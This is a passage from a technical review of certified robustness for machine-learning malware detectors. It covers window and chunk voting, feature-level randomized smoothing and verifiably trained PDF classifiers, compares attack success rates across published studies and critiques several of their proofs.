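MalConv without smoothing reaches 98.61% clean accuracy. Using four or eight windows lowers this by less than one percentage point, but using 24 lowers it by more than eight. Saha and colleagues explain that a smaller window is less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable prediction. With 24 windows, accuracy on the training files falls just as far, to 90.22%, so the model isn't simply memorising its training data.

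Certified accuracy in the first certified column rises with the number of windows, partly because the required majority falls from all the votes with four windows to 58% with 24. The attacker's block also shrinks, from 512 KB to 85 KB. When the block is fixed at 200 KB, accuracy no longer rises steadily, because the number of windows a block can touch is always a whole number. A 200 KB block can touch two windows of DRSM-8 but three of DRSM-16, so DRSM-16 certifies fewer files than DRSM-8.

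Many of the votes are close. DRSM-24 classifies 90.24% of files correctly but certifies only 53.97% at Δ = 2. The difference, more than a third of the test set, consists of malware with 12 or 13 malicious votes out of 24 and benign files with 13 or 14 benign votes. With DRSM-8, a 750 KB block can touch four windows, so only a unanimous malicious vote gives a certificate, and certified accuracy falls to 3.7%.

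### The PACE collection

All the test files come from PACE, a dataset that Saha and colleagues assembled in August 2022. It contains about 15,500 benign programs and as many malicious files from VirusShare. Roughly half of the benign programs come from SourceForge, and most of the rest come from other download sites. Copyright usually prevents researchers from sharing benign executables, so the team published a download link and a checksum for each one.

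A MalConv model trained on two older collections, from 2017 and 2020, classified 98.91% of the 2020 collection's test files correctly but labelled 12.22% of the benign programs in PACE malicious. For the DRSM experiments, the researchers started from a MalConv model trained on the 2017 files and retrained it on the 2020 files and PACE. The clean accuracies above are therefore for a detector trained on files from the same sources and month as the test files.

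### Nine attacks on DRSM

Saha and colleagues tested DRSM against nine attacks. For each model, they drew 200 malicious files that it detected. In eight of the attacks, the attacker knows the model's parameters. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so these attacks use the gradient of the base classifier where they need one. The ninth attack, GAMMA, only queries the detector. The table gives each attack's success rate.

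| Attack | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-12 | DRSM-16 | DRSM-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append up to 10 KB at the end | 82.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Fill up to 10 KB of slack space | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Extend the DOS header | 98.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Rewrite part of the DOS header | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
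| Rewrite the whole DOS header | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Change fields in the PE header | 26.5% | 10.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Displace code (Disp) | 89.5% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Replace instructions in place (IPR) | 18.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Inject benign content (GAMMA) | 24.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The two code attacks, Disp and IPR, change bytes throughout the program, so the certificate doesn't cover them. Disp moves instructions elsewhere and links them with jumps, while IPR swaps instructions for equivalent ones. DRSM still withstands both better than MalConv. Saha and colleagues suggest that the changes are scattered across different windows, leaving too few in each window to change its vote.

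Rewriting the DOS header changes only bytes at the start of the file, all in the first window, so it can change only one vote. Because ties count as malicious, losing one malicious vote changes the verdict only if the count was tied, at 2–2 with four windows or 4–4 with eight. The attack succeeded on 41.5% of the detected files for both models, so at least that share of each model's detections depended on counting ties as malicious.

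Edits to the PE header succeeded more often against DRSM-8 than against DRSM-4. The paper's tentative explanation is that the changed fields lie in more windows when the windows are smaller. This seems unlikely because the PE header is normally within the first few kilobytes, well inside the first window of both models. More tied votes among DRSM-8's 200 files would be a simpler explanation.

With 16 or more windows, almost none of the attacks evade detection, but most of them make only small edits. Appending 10 KB can change at most two of DRSM-24's windows, whatever the bytes are. The gradient attacks on headers and padding also ran for only 10 or 20 steps, and none of the white-box attacks is designed to flip the vote by changing many windows at once.

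### Bytes that move

The proof assumes that windows outside the attacker's block keep their contents, which is true whether the attacker overwrites or appends bytes. In a file shorter than 2 MB, appended bytes only replace zeros that DRSM would have added, and in a longer file DRSM drops them.

If an attacker inserts 512 bytes after the DOS header, every later byte shifts 512 places later in the file, and the last 512 bytes of each window end up in the next one. All eight windows of DRSM-8 can then differ from the originals, not just two. Saha and colleagues' threat model nevertheless lets the attacker add or modify bytes in one continuous stretch, and they say the DOS extension attack, which makes this kind of insertion, falls fully within it. The bound on touched windows doesn't support that, so the certificate strictly covers only overwritten and appended bytes.

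The DOS extension was also the most successful attack, evading DRSM-4 on 72% of files and DRSM-8 on 78%. The paper doesn't report whether any of the evading files had a certificate, so these results don't prove that one failed. The DRSM-4 numbers are consistent with no certified file evading detection, since 28% of the detected files survived the attack and about a quarter of all malware had a certificate. MalConv is also not very sensitive to position, so a shift of a few hundred bytes may leave most votes unchanged, but a proof can't assume this.

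DRSM classifies only the first 2 MB of a file, so an insertion near the start can also remove later bytes from the vote by pushing them past that limit. An attacker who inserted almost 2 MB directly after the headers would leave DRSM little to classify apart from the headers and the inserted bytes. Malware longer than 2 MB can have its harmful code past the limit without any insertion.

Short files raise the opposite problem. A 700 KB program occupies only three of DRSM-8's eight windows, and the other five contain only zeros. If one base classifier judges every window, as in the paper's formulas, it must give these five identical windows the same label, and five votes out of eight decide the verdict. DRSM-8 would then give every file of that size the same label, misclassifying either all the malicious ones or all the benign ones. Its clean accuracy is 97.79%, so either the test set has few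 files this short in one of the two classes, or the software treats padding in a way that the paper doesn't describe.

### Keeping the pieces aligned

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, extend the group's earlier detector and deal with most of these problems. They fix the size of the pieces, which they call chunks, at between 512 and 4,096 bytes, and let the number of chunks grow with the file. A short file gets fewer votes, so no chunk consists only of filler added at the end. In training, the base classifier receives one chunk per file from a random position. At test time, it labels all the chunks in order, and ties again count as malicious.

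For a patch, meaning a block of overwritten bytes, the certificate is the same as DRSM's, with the chunk size z in place of w. If the attacker writes several patches, the procedure adds up the Δ of each. With small chunks, the certificate can tolerate many scattered edits. A file of 250,000 bytes has 489 chunks of 512 bytes, and 100 single-byte edits can touch at most 100 of them, so a malicious verdict with at least 345 votes, about 71%, would survive.

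Certifying against appended bytes requires a smaller margin than certifying against overwritten ones. Appended bytes create new chunks, which at worst all vote benign, but they leave the old malicious votes in place. Each new benign vote narrows the margin by one, while a vote that changes from malicious to benign narrows it by two. Gibert and colleagues therefore require n_m ≥ n_b + Δ for appended bytes instead of n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

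To cover insertions elsewhere in the file, they pad the headers and each section with zeros before chunking, so that their lengths are multiples of the chunk size. Every section then begins at the start of a chunk. If the attacker inserts a new section, the later sections move by a whole number of chunks, so their chunks keep the same contents and votes. The proof covers payloads at the end of an existing section, between sections, in new sections and after the last section. It doesn't cover bytes inserted in the middle of a section, which still shift the rest of that section.

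The margin required by the rule for insertions appears to be one vote too small, though. With 512-byte chunks, a file of 2,047 bytes has four chunks, the last of them one byte short. Suppose the vote is 3–1 for malicious and the last chunk is one of the three. If the attacker appends 512 bytes, the first byte completes the fourth chunk and the other 511 form a fifth. If both of these chunks vote benign, the count becomes 2–3 and the verdict changes. But Δ is ⌈512/512⌉ + 1 = 2, so the original margin of two votes satisfied the rule.

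The mistake is counting the existing chunk as one lost vote, although a change in its label moves the margin by two. Requiring a margin of Δ + 1 would fix this. The alignment step avoids the problem when a payload starts in a new chunk, but not when it first fills the zeros at the end of an existing section. One vote makes little difference to the results in a file with hundreds of chunks.

Changes to the headers are harder to dismiss. A new section needs an entry in the section table, and the pointers to any later sections have to change too. The insertion rule counts the payload but not these edits, each of which could change the vote of another chunk. The alignment step also reads each section's boundaries from the headers, so an attacker who alters those fields might change where the detector adds its zeros and shift the chunks despite the alignment. A complete certificate would have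 to treat the fields that determine the alignment separately from ordinary bytes.

### What the chunk votes certify on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues tested their detectors on BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020. They used only files of up to 1 MB, 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious. They trained on the older files and tested on the newest. With MalConv as the base classifier and chunks of 512 bytes, clean accuracy was 96.06%, compared with 96.96% without smoothing.

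The table below lists this detector's certified accuracies, with all sizes given as percentages of the original file. The first column, derived from the two rules, shows roughly what share of the chunks must vote for the correct label.

| Correct votes needed | Size of patch | Certified accuracy | Size of insertion | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 94.77% | 10% | 94.94% |
| 60% | 10% | 93.49% | 20% | 93.68% |
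| 70% | 20% | 88.21% | 40% | 88.49% |
| 80% | 30% | 80.46% | 60% | 81.78% |
| 90% | 40% | 62.49% | 80% | 65.08% |
| 95% | 45% | 40.26% | 90% | 43.06% |
| more than 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Certifying a file against an insertion takes about the same majority as certifying it against a patch half that size, so the two sets of results follow almost the same pattern. Both end at zero because a patch covering half the file, or an insertion as long as the file, can outweigh even a unanimous vote once the extra chunk in Δ is counted.

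Larger chunks generally give weaker certificates. With 4,096-byte chunks, certified accuracy against a 40% patch falls to 49.06%. Some of the files are very small, and a 10,000-byte program has only three such chunks, so an attacker who alters two of them can win the vote.

These certified accuracies are far higher than DRSM's, and clean accuracy stays high with chunks about 170 times smaller than DRSM-24's windows. This result doesn't fit well with Saha and colleagues' explanation that small windows hold too little evidence. The two papers use different files and training, and they measure the attacker's block differently. A block that is 10% of a BODMAS file is at most 100 KB and usually much less.

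*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the way of cutting the file matters less than these other differences. It compares both kinds of detector, trained on the same 2017 files, with four networks as base classifiers. With MalConv, fixed-size chunks and a fixed number of windows both had an F1 score of 0.94, a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With the other three networks, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.02.

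The table also implies that in 62% of the BODMAS test files, about nine in ten 512-byte chunks vote for the correct label. This much agreement is surprising, because malicious and benign executables both contain stretches of zeros and common library code, which give little evidence of whether a program is harmful. Compressed or encrypted malware could account for some of the agreement, because its bytes look much the same throughout, but the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

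### Attacks on the chunk votes

Gibert and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 malicious files and used a genetic algorithm to improve the attacker's bytes over 50 rounds. The percentages below are the shares of all 500 files that each detector still classified as malicious. Each detector uses MalConv, and the chunks are 512 bytes. The last column gives the share certified against changes of the kind and size the attack makes.

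| Attack | MalConv alone | Random deletion | Chunk votes | Chunk votes, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes appended and in slack space | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes between headers and first section | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten sections of benign content (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
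| All of these combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

Chunk voting performs well against every attack. In most rows, its certified share is higher than the share that the other detectors actually caught. The advantage depends somewhat on the base classifier. With MalConvGCT, a later relative of MalConv, as the base classifier and 2,048-byte chunks, the smoothed detector caught 93.0% of the GAMMA files, slightly less than the unsmoothed detector's 93.8%. Reducing the chunks to 512 bytes raised the smoothed detector's share to 94.6%.

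The column for random deletion is not a fair test of RS-Del, because Gibert and colleagues deleted each byte with a probability of only 3%. They describe this as the setting of the original paper, but Huang and colleagues' results on Windows malware use deletion probabilities between 90% and 99.9%, including 97%. The 3% may come from confusing the bytes deleted with the bytes kept. By RS-Del's formula, a detector that deletes 3% of the bytes cannot certify even one edit. The comparison shows that chunk votes withstand these attacks better than a lightly randomized MalConv, but not how they compare with RS-Del as its developers used it.

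### Random and sequential chunks

In *A Robust Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, the same group (Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) also tried setting the chunk length to a fixed percentage of the file and classified a chosen number of chunks. In the random scheme, the chunks start at random positions and may overlap. In the sequential scheme, they lie next to each other, starting from the beginning of the file.

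A chunk of neighbouring bytes is less likely to contain anything the attacker wrote than the same number of bytes chosen at random. Suppose each chunk covers 10% of a file and the attacker has overwritten a block of 5% somewhere in the middle. A randomly placed chunk overlaps that block about one time in six, so about five out of six votes come from untouched bytes. If the detector instead kept a random 10% of the bytes, practically every copy would include some of the attacker's.

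This design also removes the 2 MB limit, because the chunks scale with the file. But the simple proof no longer works. An insertion lengthens the file, which changes the length of every chunk and nearly all the boundaries, so the attacker is no longer confined to a known number of votes. The paper presents the two schemes as a practical defence and lists no certificate among its contributions. On BODMAS, both schemes resisted the attacks better than both a detector without smoothing and one that blanks out random bytes.

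### Outvoting the malware

In every version of the vote, an attacker who can't change the malicious chunks can still add enough benign ones to outnumber them. Gibert and colleagues tested this by injecting increasing amounts of content from harmless programs into malware. Detection fell sharply once the injected content was as long as the original file, which is also the limit of what their certificates cover. They acknowledge this as a key vulnerability, but point out that payloads of a few hundred bytes, which are enough to fool many other detectors, don't fool theirs.

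EXE-Bench tests detectors against injections of up to several megabytes. Ponte and colleagues altered 5,000 malicious files by overwriting the DOS header, inserting up to 4,096 bytes behind the headers or injecting up to 50 sections from benign programs. They then plotted each detector's detection rate against the size of the change. The area under that curve is the robustness score, where 1 means the detector caught every file at every size.

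| Base network | No smoothing | Fixed-size chunks | Fixed number of windows | Random chunks | Sequential chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Voting helped the two networks that were weakest without it and hurt the other two. Ponte and colleagues suspect that the injected sections produce many chunks that look completely legitimate, which then sway the majority vote. They also acknowledge that BBDnn scores high without smoothing because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, which excludes much of the injected content. An attacker who placed the same content earlier could push the malicious code out of that range instead.

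The scores for the voting detectors may be too high. Attacking them directly would have taken more computing power than the researchers had, so they reused files optimised against other models. None of this contradicts the certificates, because the score gives most weight to changes of several megabytes, and a typical malicious file is too small to be certified against changes that large. For example, a 250 KB program cannot be certified once the attacker adds another 250 KB.

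## Smoothing over extracted features

Certificates based on the number of changed bytes are little help against metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code. A metamorphic engine swaps instructions for equivalent ones throughout a program, so it can change far more bytes than RS-Del covers, in too many places for a vote over windows to tolerate. Smoothing over features is attractive mainly because the features that a detector extracts may change much less. In this approach, the detector votes over altered copies of the feature list instead of the file.

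*Towards Certified Malware Detection*, a preprint by Nandakrishna Giri and colleagues, gives two further reasons. Processing raw bytes takes a lot of computation, and a method that alters only the feature list works with any model, including tree ensembles.

### The Gaussian certificate

The usual certificate for lists of numbers comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add an independent random number to every input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the base classifier calls at least a share p of these noisy copies malicious, with p above one half, the verdict survives every change shorter than

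R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies.

This holds because the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the file, and an attacker who changes the features by δ moves the cloud by δ without changing its shape. The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and its malicious side behind the moving cloud. After the move, this classifier labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the copies malicious, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. That share stays above one half if ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without more information about the base classifier.

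Giri and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.3 in which 90 of 100 copies receive a malicious vote. They put the lower confidence bound on the true share at 0.78, and Φ⁻¹(0.78) is about 0.77, so the radius is 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.23. (Their formula for the bound actually gives about 0.77 at most, which lowers the radius to 0.22.)

The theorem doesn't require continuous features, because a guarantee that covers every list of numbers within 0.23 of the original also covers the lists that contain only whole numbers. A detector can round the noisy values or clip them to a permitted range, since that step counts as part of the base classifier in the proof. But the detector must add noise to every feature that the attacker may change, and the noise distribution must not depend on the file.

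### Feature groups, ablation and noise

Giri and colleagues divide the 2,381 features of an earlier EMBER edition into groups of about 50 related features. To make each altered copy, they keep a random 80% of the groups and set the rest to zero, which they call ablation. They then add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. The detector classifies 50 such copies with LightGBM, a tree ensemble, and returns the majority verdict.

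The malware consists of 26,452 files from VirusShare, and the benign programs come from Windows, GitHub and a public dataset. Training used 80% of the files, and testing used the rest. Clean accuracy was 99.81% with smoothing and 99.75% without it.

For the attack, they ran the test malware through PyMetaEngine, a metamorphic engine. In a second set of tests, they also added noise to the features of the rewritten files. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught.

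| Test | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 99.77% | 99.87% |
| Rewritten by PyMetaEngine | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, noise in 10% of groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, noise in 20% of groups | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| Rewritten, noise in 30% of groups | 87.92% | 99.70% |
| Rewritten, noise in 40% of groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Giri and colleagues conclude that metamorphic rewriting seriously weakens the unsmoothed detector, but the second row shows no such effect. Detection falls only when they add the noise, which changes the feature list directly. An attacker has to submit a file, and there may be no working program with those features. The noise also resembles the alterations used to train the smoothed model, so its strong results are little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who chooses changes to defeat it.

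Giri and colleagues alter only malicious files during training. A model could therefore learn to treat zeroed groups as a sign of malware, although the copies of benign files also have zeroed groups at test time. The reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 0.25% on unaltered files, so this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. The rate is about 1% with noise in 40% of the groups.

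They repeated the experiment with MalConv, adding the noise to the eight numbers that represent each byte. When they corrupted 40% of the bytes, accuracy fell to 65.54% without smoothing and 94.76% with it. The unsmoothed MalConv still caught all the malware and erred only by labelling benign files malicious, so corrupting bytes in this way does not help an attacker evade detection. On unaltered files, the smoothed version missed 2.89% of the malware, compared with 0.74% for ordinary MalConv.

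The preprint plots certified radii for the rewritten files but gives no certified accuracy. With σ = 0.3 and 50 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 0.30.

### Why the radius doesn't follow from this noise

Giri and colleagues calculate the radius with the Gaussian formula, although most features in a copy receive no Gaussian noise. Each feature is set to zero in about 20% of the copies, receives noise in 8% and is unchanged in 72%. A small example shows that the formula can fail under these conditions.

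Suppose the base classifier labels a copy malicious whenever one particular feature is at most 0.50, and a malicious file's value for that feature is exactly 0.50. The classifier labels all the untouched copies, all the zeroed copies and half of the noisy copies malicious, which is 96% of the total. In a sample of 50 copies, that would be 48 malicious votes, and the formula would give a radius of about 0.23.

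The attacker then raises the feature to 0.51. The untouched copies switch to benign, and the malicious share falls to about 24%. A change of 0.01 has reversed a verdict that was supposed to withstand any change smaller than 0.23. If every copy had received Gaussian noise on this feature, as the theorem requires, the malicious share before the change would have been only 50%, and the file would have had no certificate.

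Decision trees split on thresholds of this kind. Training on altered copies should make a real model less dependent on a single feature, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any base classifier.

To find the maximum radius for each file, the preprint's method searches for the largest σ at which the lower bound on the vote share is still above one half. This σ can give a very small radius, because Φ⁻¹ of the bound approaches zero as the bound approaches one half. For instance, a bound of 0.84 at σ = 0.3 gives a radius of 0.30, while a bound of 0.51 at σ = 2 gives only 0.05. Choosing σ separately for each file also breaks the condition that the noise must not depend on the input.

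Ablation could support a valid certificate by the same argument as for deleted or masked bytes. Here, though, each group is missing from only 20% of the copies, so an attacker who changes one group can affect the other 80%, and the majority vote is not guaranteed to hold. If each copy kept only 5 of the 48 or so groups, a near-unanimous vote would survive changes of any size to any five groups. But an attacker who appends data can change the whole byte histogram, whose 256 entries alone fill more than five groups.

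### CertRob and noise fitted to the features

*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024), presented at the peer-reviewed conference TrustCom, applies randomized smoothing to the features of PDFs. According to Giri and colleagues, it constrains the features during smoothing and prioritizes them using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's output. Its certificate is meant to defend against attacks on real PDFs as well as on feature lists. Giri and colleagues don't specify its features, noise distribution or unit of radius, and they don't report its dataset, clean accuracy or certified accuracy.

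Whether the Gaussian theorem fits such a design depends on when the detector sets its priorities. If it fixes them once, after training, each feature i can have its own noise level σᵢ. Rescaling the features then turns the standard theorem into the condition

√(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i. A feature with more noise can change by more, and one without noise cannot change at all. If the detector instead calculates Shapley values afresh for every file, an attacker who edits the file also changes the noise, and the theorem no longer applies.

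Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues tested this kind of weighting in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (NeurIPS 2021), first in adversarial training of a PDF classifier with 135 features. The attack, EvadeML, adds, removes and swaps objects in real PDFs. An ordinarily trained classifier withstood 11.1% of the attacks. Training with equal limits on all features raised this to 87.4%, and limits based on how the features vary together in benign files raised it to 92.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.52% to 97.83% with the limits based on benign files.

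These PDF results are not certified. Erdemir and colleagues tested their certificates only on a dataset of Twitter spammers. For the model trained with fitted limits, smoothing with equal noise certified 61.8% of samples, and smoothing with noise fitted to legitimate accounts certified 90.11%. The two methods certify regions of different shapes, so the one with the higher percentage does not necessarily cover every change that the other covers.

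In the peer-reviewed paper *Certified Robustness of Malware Deep Learning Identification Model Based on Random Smoothing*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2023) smooth over malware features with Bernoulli noise, which suits features with only two values. They add noise only to features that the malicious function doesn't need, arguing that noise on all features may produce samples that have lost that function. On three datasets, their average certified radius was 2.67 to 4.37 times that of the method they compared it with.

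The noisy copies in a smoothing proof don't have to work as malware, so the better reason to leave some features alone is that adding noise to features the attacker cannot change lowers accuracy for no benefit. But the certificate then depends heavily on the list of features the malware doesn't need. If an attacker achieves the same malicious effect another way, the edit may change features that received no noise, and the certificate won't cover it.

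### From a feature radius to a file

A radius has a fairly clear meaning for images because every pixel uses the same scale. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. File features have no common scale, so a radius is harder to interpret for them.

Suppose a PDF detector counts pages, objects and streams (blocks of data), and each inserted page adds one page, two objects and one stream. The last row of the table shows these changes divided by 50, 500 and 100, as a detector might do to bring the counts to similar scales.

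| | Original | 1 page inserted | 100 pages inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 4 | 5 | 104 |
| Objects | 20 | 22 | 220 |
| Streams | 6 | 7 | 106 |
| Distance in raw counts | 0 | 2.4 | 245 |
| Distance after scaling | 0 | 0.023 | 2.3 |

With raw counts, a radius of 0.23 doesn't cover the insertion of even one page. After scaling, it covers ten inserted pages but not eleven, although an attacker can insert the eleventh as easily as the first. The subtree distance for PDFs avoids this problem by counting all insertions under the page tree as one edit.

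Recording only whether paths are present doesn't solve the problem for Gaussian smoothing. In Chen and colleagues' data, insertions under /Root/Pages can flip 1,195 features, which moves a PDF a distance of up to √1,195, or about 34.6. Certifying that distance at 95% confidence would require a σ of about 11, even if all 4,000 votes agreed. Two PDFs that differ in 100 paths are only 10 apart, so that much noise would make them hard to distinguish.

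The same difficulty affects Windows programs. Erdemir and colleagues found that attacks which add bytes to executables without changing their core functionality altered three groups of EMBER features together: the byte histogram, a histogram combining byte values with entropy, and the section information. EMBER also records the file size. Giri and colleagues don't mention rescaling their features. Without rescaling, appending a single byte changes the size by 1, which is more than three times their largest possible radius at σ = 0.3.

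They report that most of PyMetaEngine's rewrites keep a cosine similarity above 99% with the original features. But cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers, and large entries dominate it. If only the file size changed, from 250,000 to 260,000 bytes, the similarity would stay close to 100% even though the distance between the two lists would be 10,000. To connect the certificate to the attack, they would have to show that the rewritten files lie within the certified radii of the originals, but the radii they plot are centred on the rewritten files.

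*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) objects more broadly to defences borrowed from image classification. Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) explains the objection: a change to an image has to be too small for people to notice, while a change to malware can be large as long as the program still runs.

For some features, we can work out which file edits a radius covers. For example, a detector might use only the byte histogram, which records each byte value's share of the file. Appending a bytes to a file of n bytes moves the histogram by at most √2 × a/(n + a), whatever the bytes are. A valid radius of 0.23 would cover any appended content up to about 19% of the file's length, or some 48,000 bytes for a 250,000-byte program. It would also cover any reordering of the bytes, since that leaves the histogram unchanged, even though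 the reordering could amount to thousands of edits under a byte-level certificate.

A typical share in a byte histogram is about 0.004, so noise with σ = 0.3 would overwhelm most differences between programs and make the detector less accurate. Less noise would preserve those differences but shrink the certified radius in proportion.

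## Training a PDF classifier against inserted and deleted subtrees

Chen and colleagues measure edits on a PDF's tree of objects, so inserting any number of pages counts as one edit. They train a neural network so that formal analysis can prove, for most malware, that no edit within a stated part of the tree makes the classifier label the file benign. Their main model classifies 99.74% of the test files correctly, with a false positive rate of 0.56%. Its certified accuracy averages 92.27% over three kinds of edit.

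The proof starts from a range of possible values for each network input, so it needs features whose ranges stay narrow when an attacker edits the file. PDFrate's counts are unsuitable because an attacker can raise them almost without limit, and few useful networks would classify a file the same way across such wide ranges.

Hidost's binary path features work better. Each path belongs to a single subtree under the root, and each subtree's features form one contiguous block in the feature list. An insertion under /Root/Pages can therefore change only one block. Inserted paths that aren't among the classifier's features have no effect on it.

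### Counting changed subtrees

If S(x) is the set of subtrees directly under the root of a PDF x, the subtree distance between x and x′ is the size of the set

(S(x) ∪ S(x′)) − (S(x) ∩ S(x′)),

which contains every subtree found in one PDF but not in the other. Taken literally, this would count a change inside an existing subtree twice, because the old and new versions are different members of the set. Chen and colleagues count such a change once, so in practice the distance is the number of root entries, such as /Pages or /Metadata, whose contents differ.

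Even at a distance of one, an attacker can choose any of 42 subtrees and make any number of changes inside it. Changes to /Root/Metadata affect at most four features, which allows 16 combinations. The 1,195 features under /Root/Pages allow 2^1,195 combinations, or more than 10^359. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues show a malicious PDF that evaded Gmail's scanner with 12,188 extra objects under /Root/Pages, which together count as a distance of one from the original.

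### Five properties

The paper defines five robustness properties. A property holds for a malicious PDF if none of the edits that property allows can change the classifier's verdict to benign.

| Property | Allowed edits | Subtree distance | Average regions to check per test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletions within any one subtree | 1 | 4.6 |
| B | Insertions within any one subtree | 1 | 42 |
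| C | Deletions within any two subtrees | 2 | 9.9 |
| D | Insertions within any 41 of the 42 subtrees | 41 | 42 |
| E | Insertions anywhere | 42 | 1 |

A region is the set of all inputs the attacker can reach after choosing which subtrees to edit. Property B allows 42 choices, so the analysis has to check 42 regions per file. Property A allows only as many choices as the file has subtrees, which is 4.6 on average because most of these malicious PDFs have little structure. Property C lets an attacker empty two subtrees, which could be nearly half of a typical file's tree.

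Deletions can also remove the exploit. One malicious PDF in the paper has three subtrees, /Type, /Pages and /OpenAction, and property A allows the attacker to delete /OpenAction and its script. The classifier must still classify the remaining PDF as malicious, even though it is now harmless. Chen and colleagues accept this because running every variant in a sandbox during training would take too long. They require only that the edited PDFs have correct syntax, and they use the false positive rate to judge whether the properties are too broad.

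### From allowed edits to a training loss

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less support. Verifiably robust training adds a loss for the worst edit within a property. It works as follows:

1. For a malicious training file, choose one of the regions. If the attacker may insert into a subtree, its inputs range from their current values up to 1. If the attacker may delete, they range from 0 up to their current values. All other inputs stay fixed.
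2. Carry these ranges through the network to get a lower bound on the margin, which is the malicious score minus the benign score.
3. Calculate the loss that the network would have at this bound.
4. Add the ordinary loss on the unedited file and change the weights to reduce the total.

For a file x with label y and a set D(x) of allowed edits, the total is

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃)), with the maximum taken over all x̃ in D(x).

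Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so step 3 replaces it with an upper bound. After training, a file is certified if the lower bound on the margin is positive in every region. The ranges also include impossible values such as 0.5, which can make a proof harder to obtain but cannot make it wrong.

The simplest way to do step 2 is interval bound propagation, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, a 2026 paper, describes as a way to obtain sound lower bounds on differences between class scores. Each range has a centre μ and a half-width r. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, a layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

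μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. Chen and colleagues' network then applies a ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

These ranges are often much too wide. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) attributes this to dependence between variables. Two units may use the same input, but plain intervals allow it to have a different value in each. Symbolic intervals avoid part of the problem by keeping each unit's bounds as linear expressions in the original inputs for as long as possible.

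A ReLU breaks the linear expression if its input z can be either negative or positive. For z between l and u, with l < 0 < u, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) places the output between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l).

The two-line version keeps some of the dependence on the inputs and, on average, removes 59.64% more of the overestimation than the earlier symbolic method. The PDF classifier uses this version. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana worked on both methods and on the classifier.

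### A network with two features

Consider a network with one hidden unit. Feature x₁ records a path to a script, and feature x₂ records a metadata path that is common in benign PDFs. The network calculates

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and h = ReLU(z).

The network's malicious score is 2h and its benign score is h + 0.5, so the margin is h − 0.5. A malicious PDF with the script but no metadata has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. This gives h = 2 and a margin of 1.5, so the network classifies the file correctly.

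If the attacker can insert the metadata, x₂ ranges from 0 to 1. Its centre and half-width are both 0.5, so z has a centre of 0.5 and a half-width of 1.5. Therefore z lies between −1 and 2, and h lies between 0 and 2.

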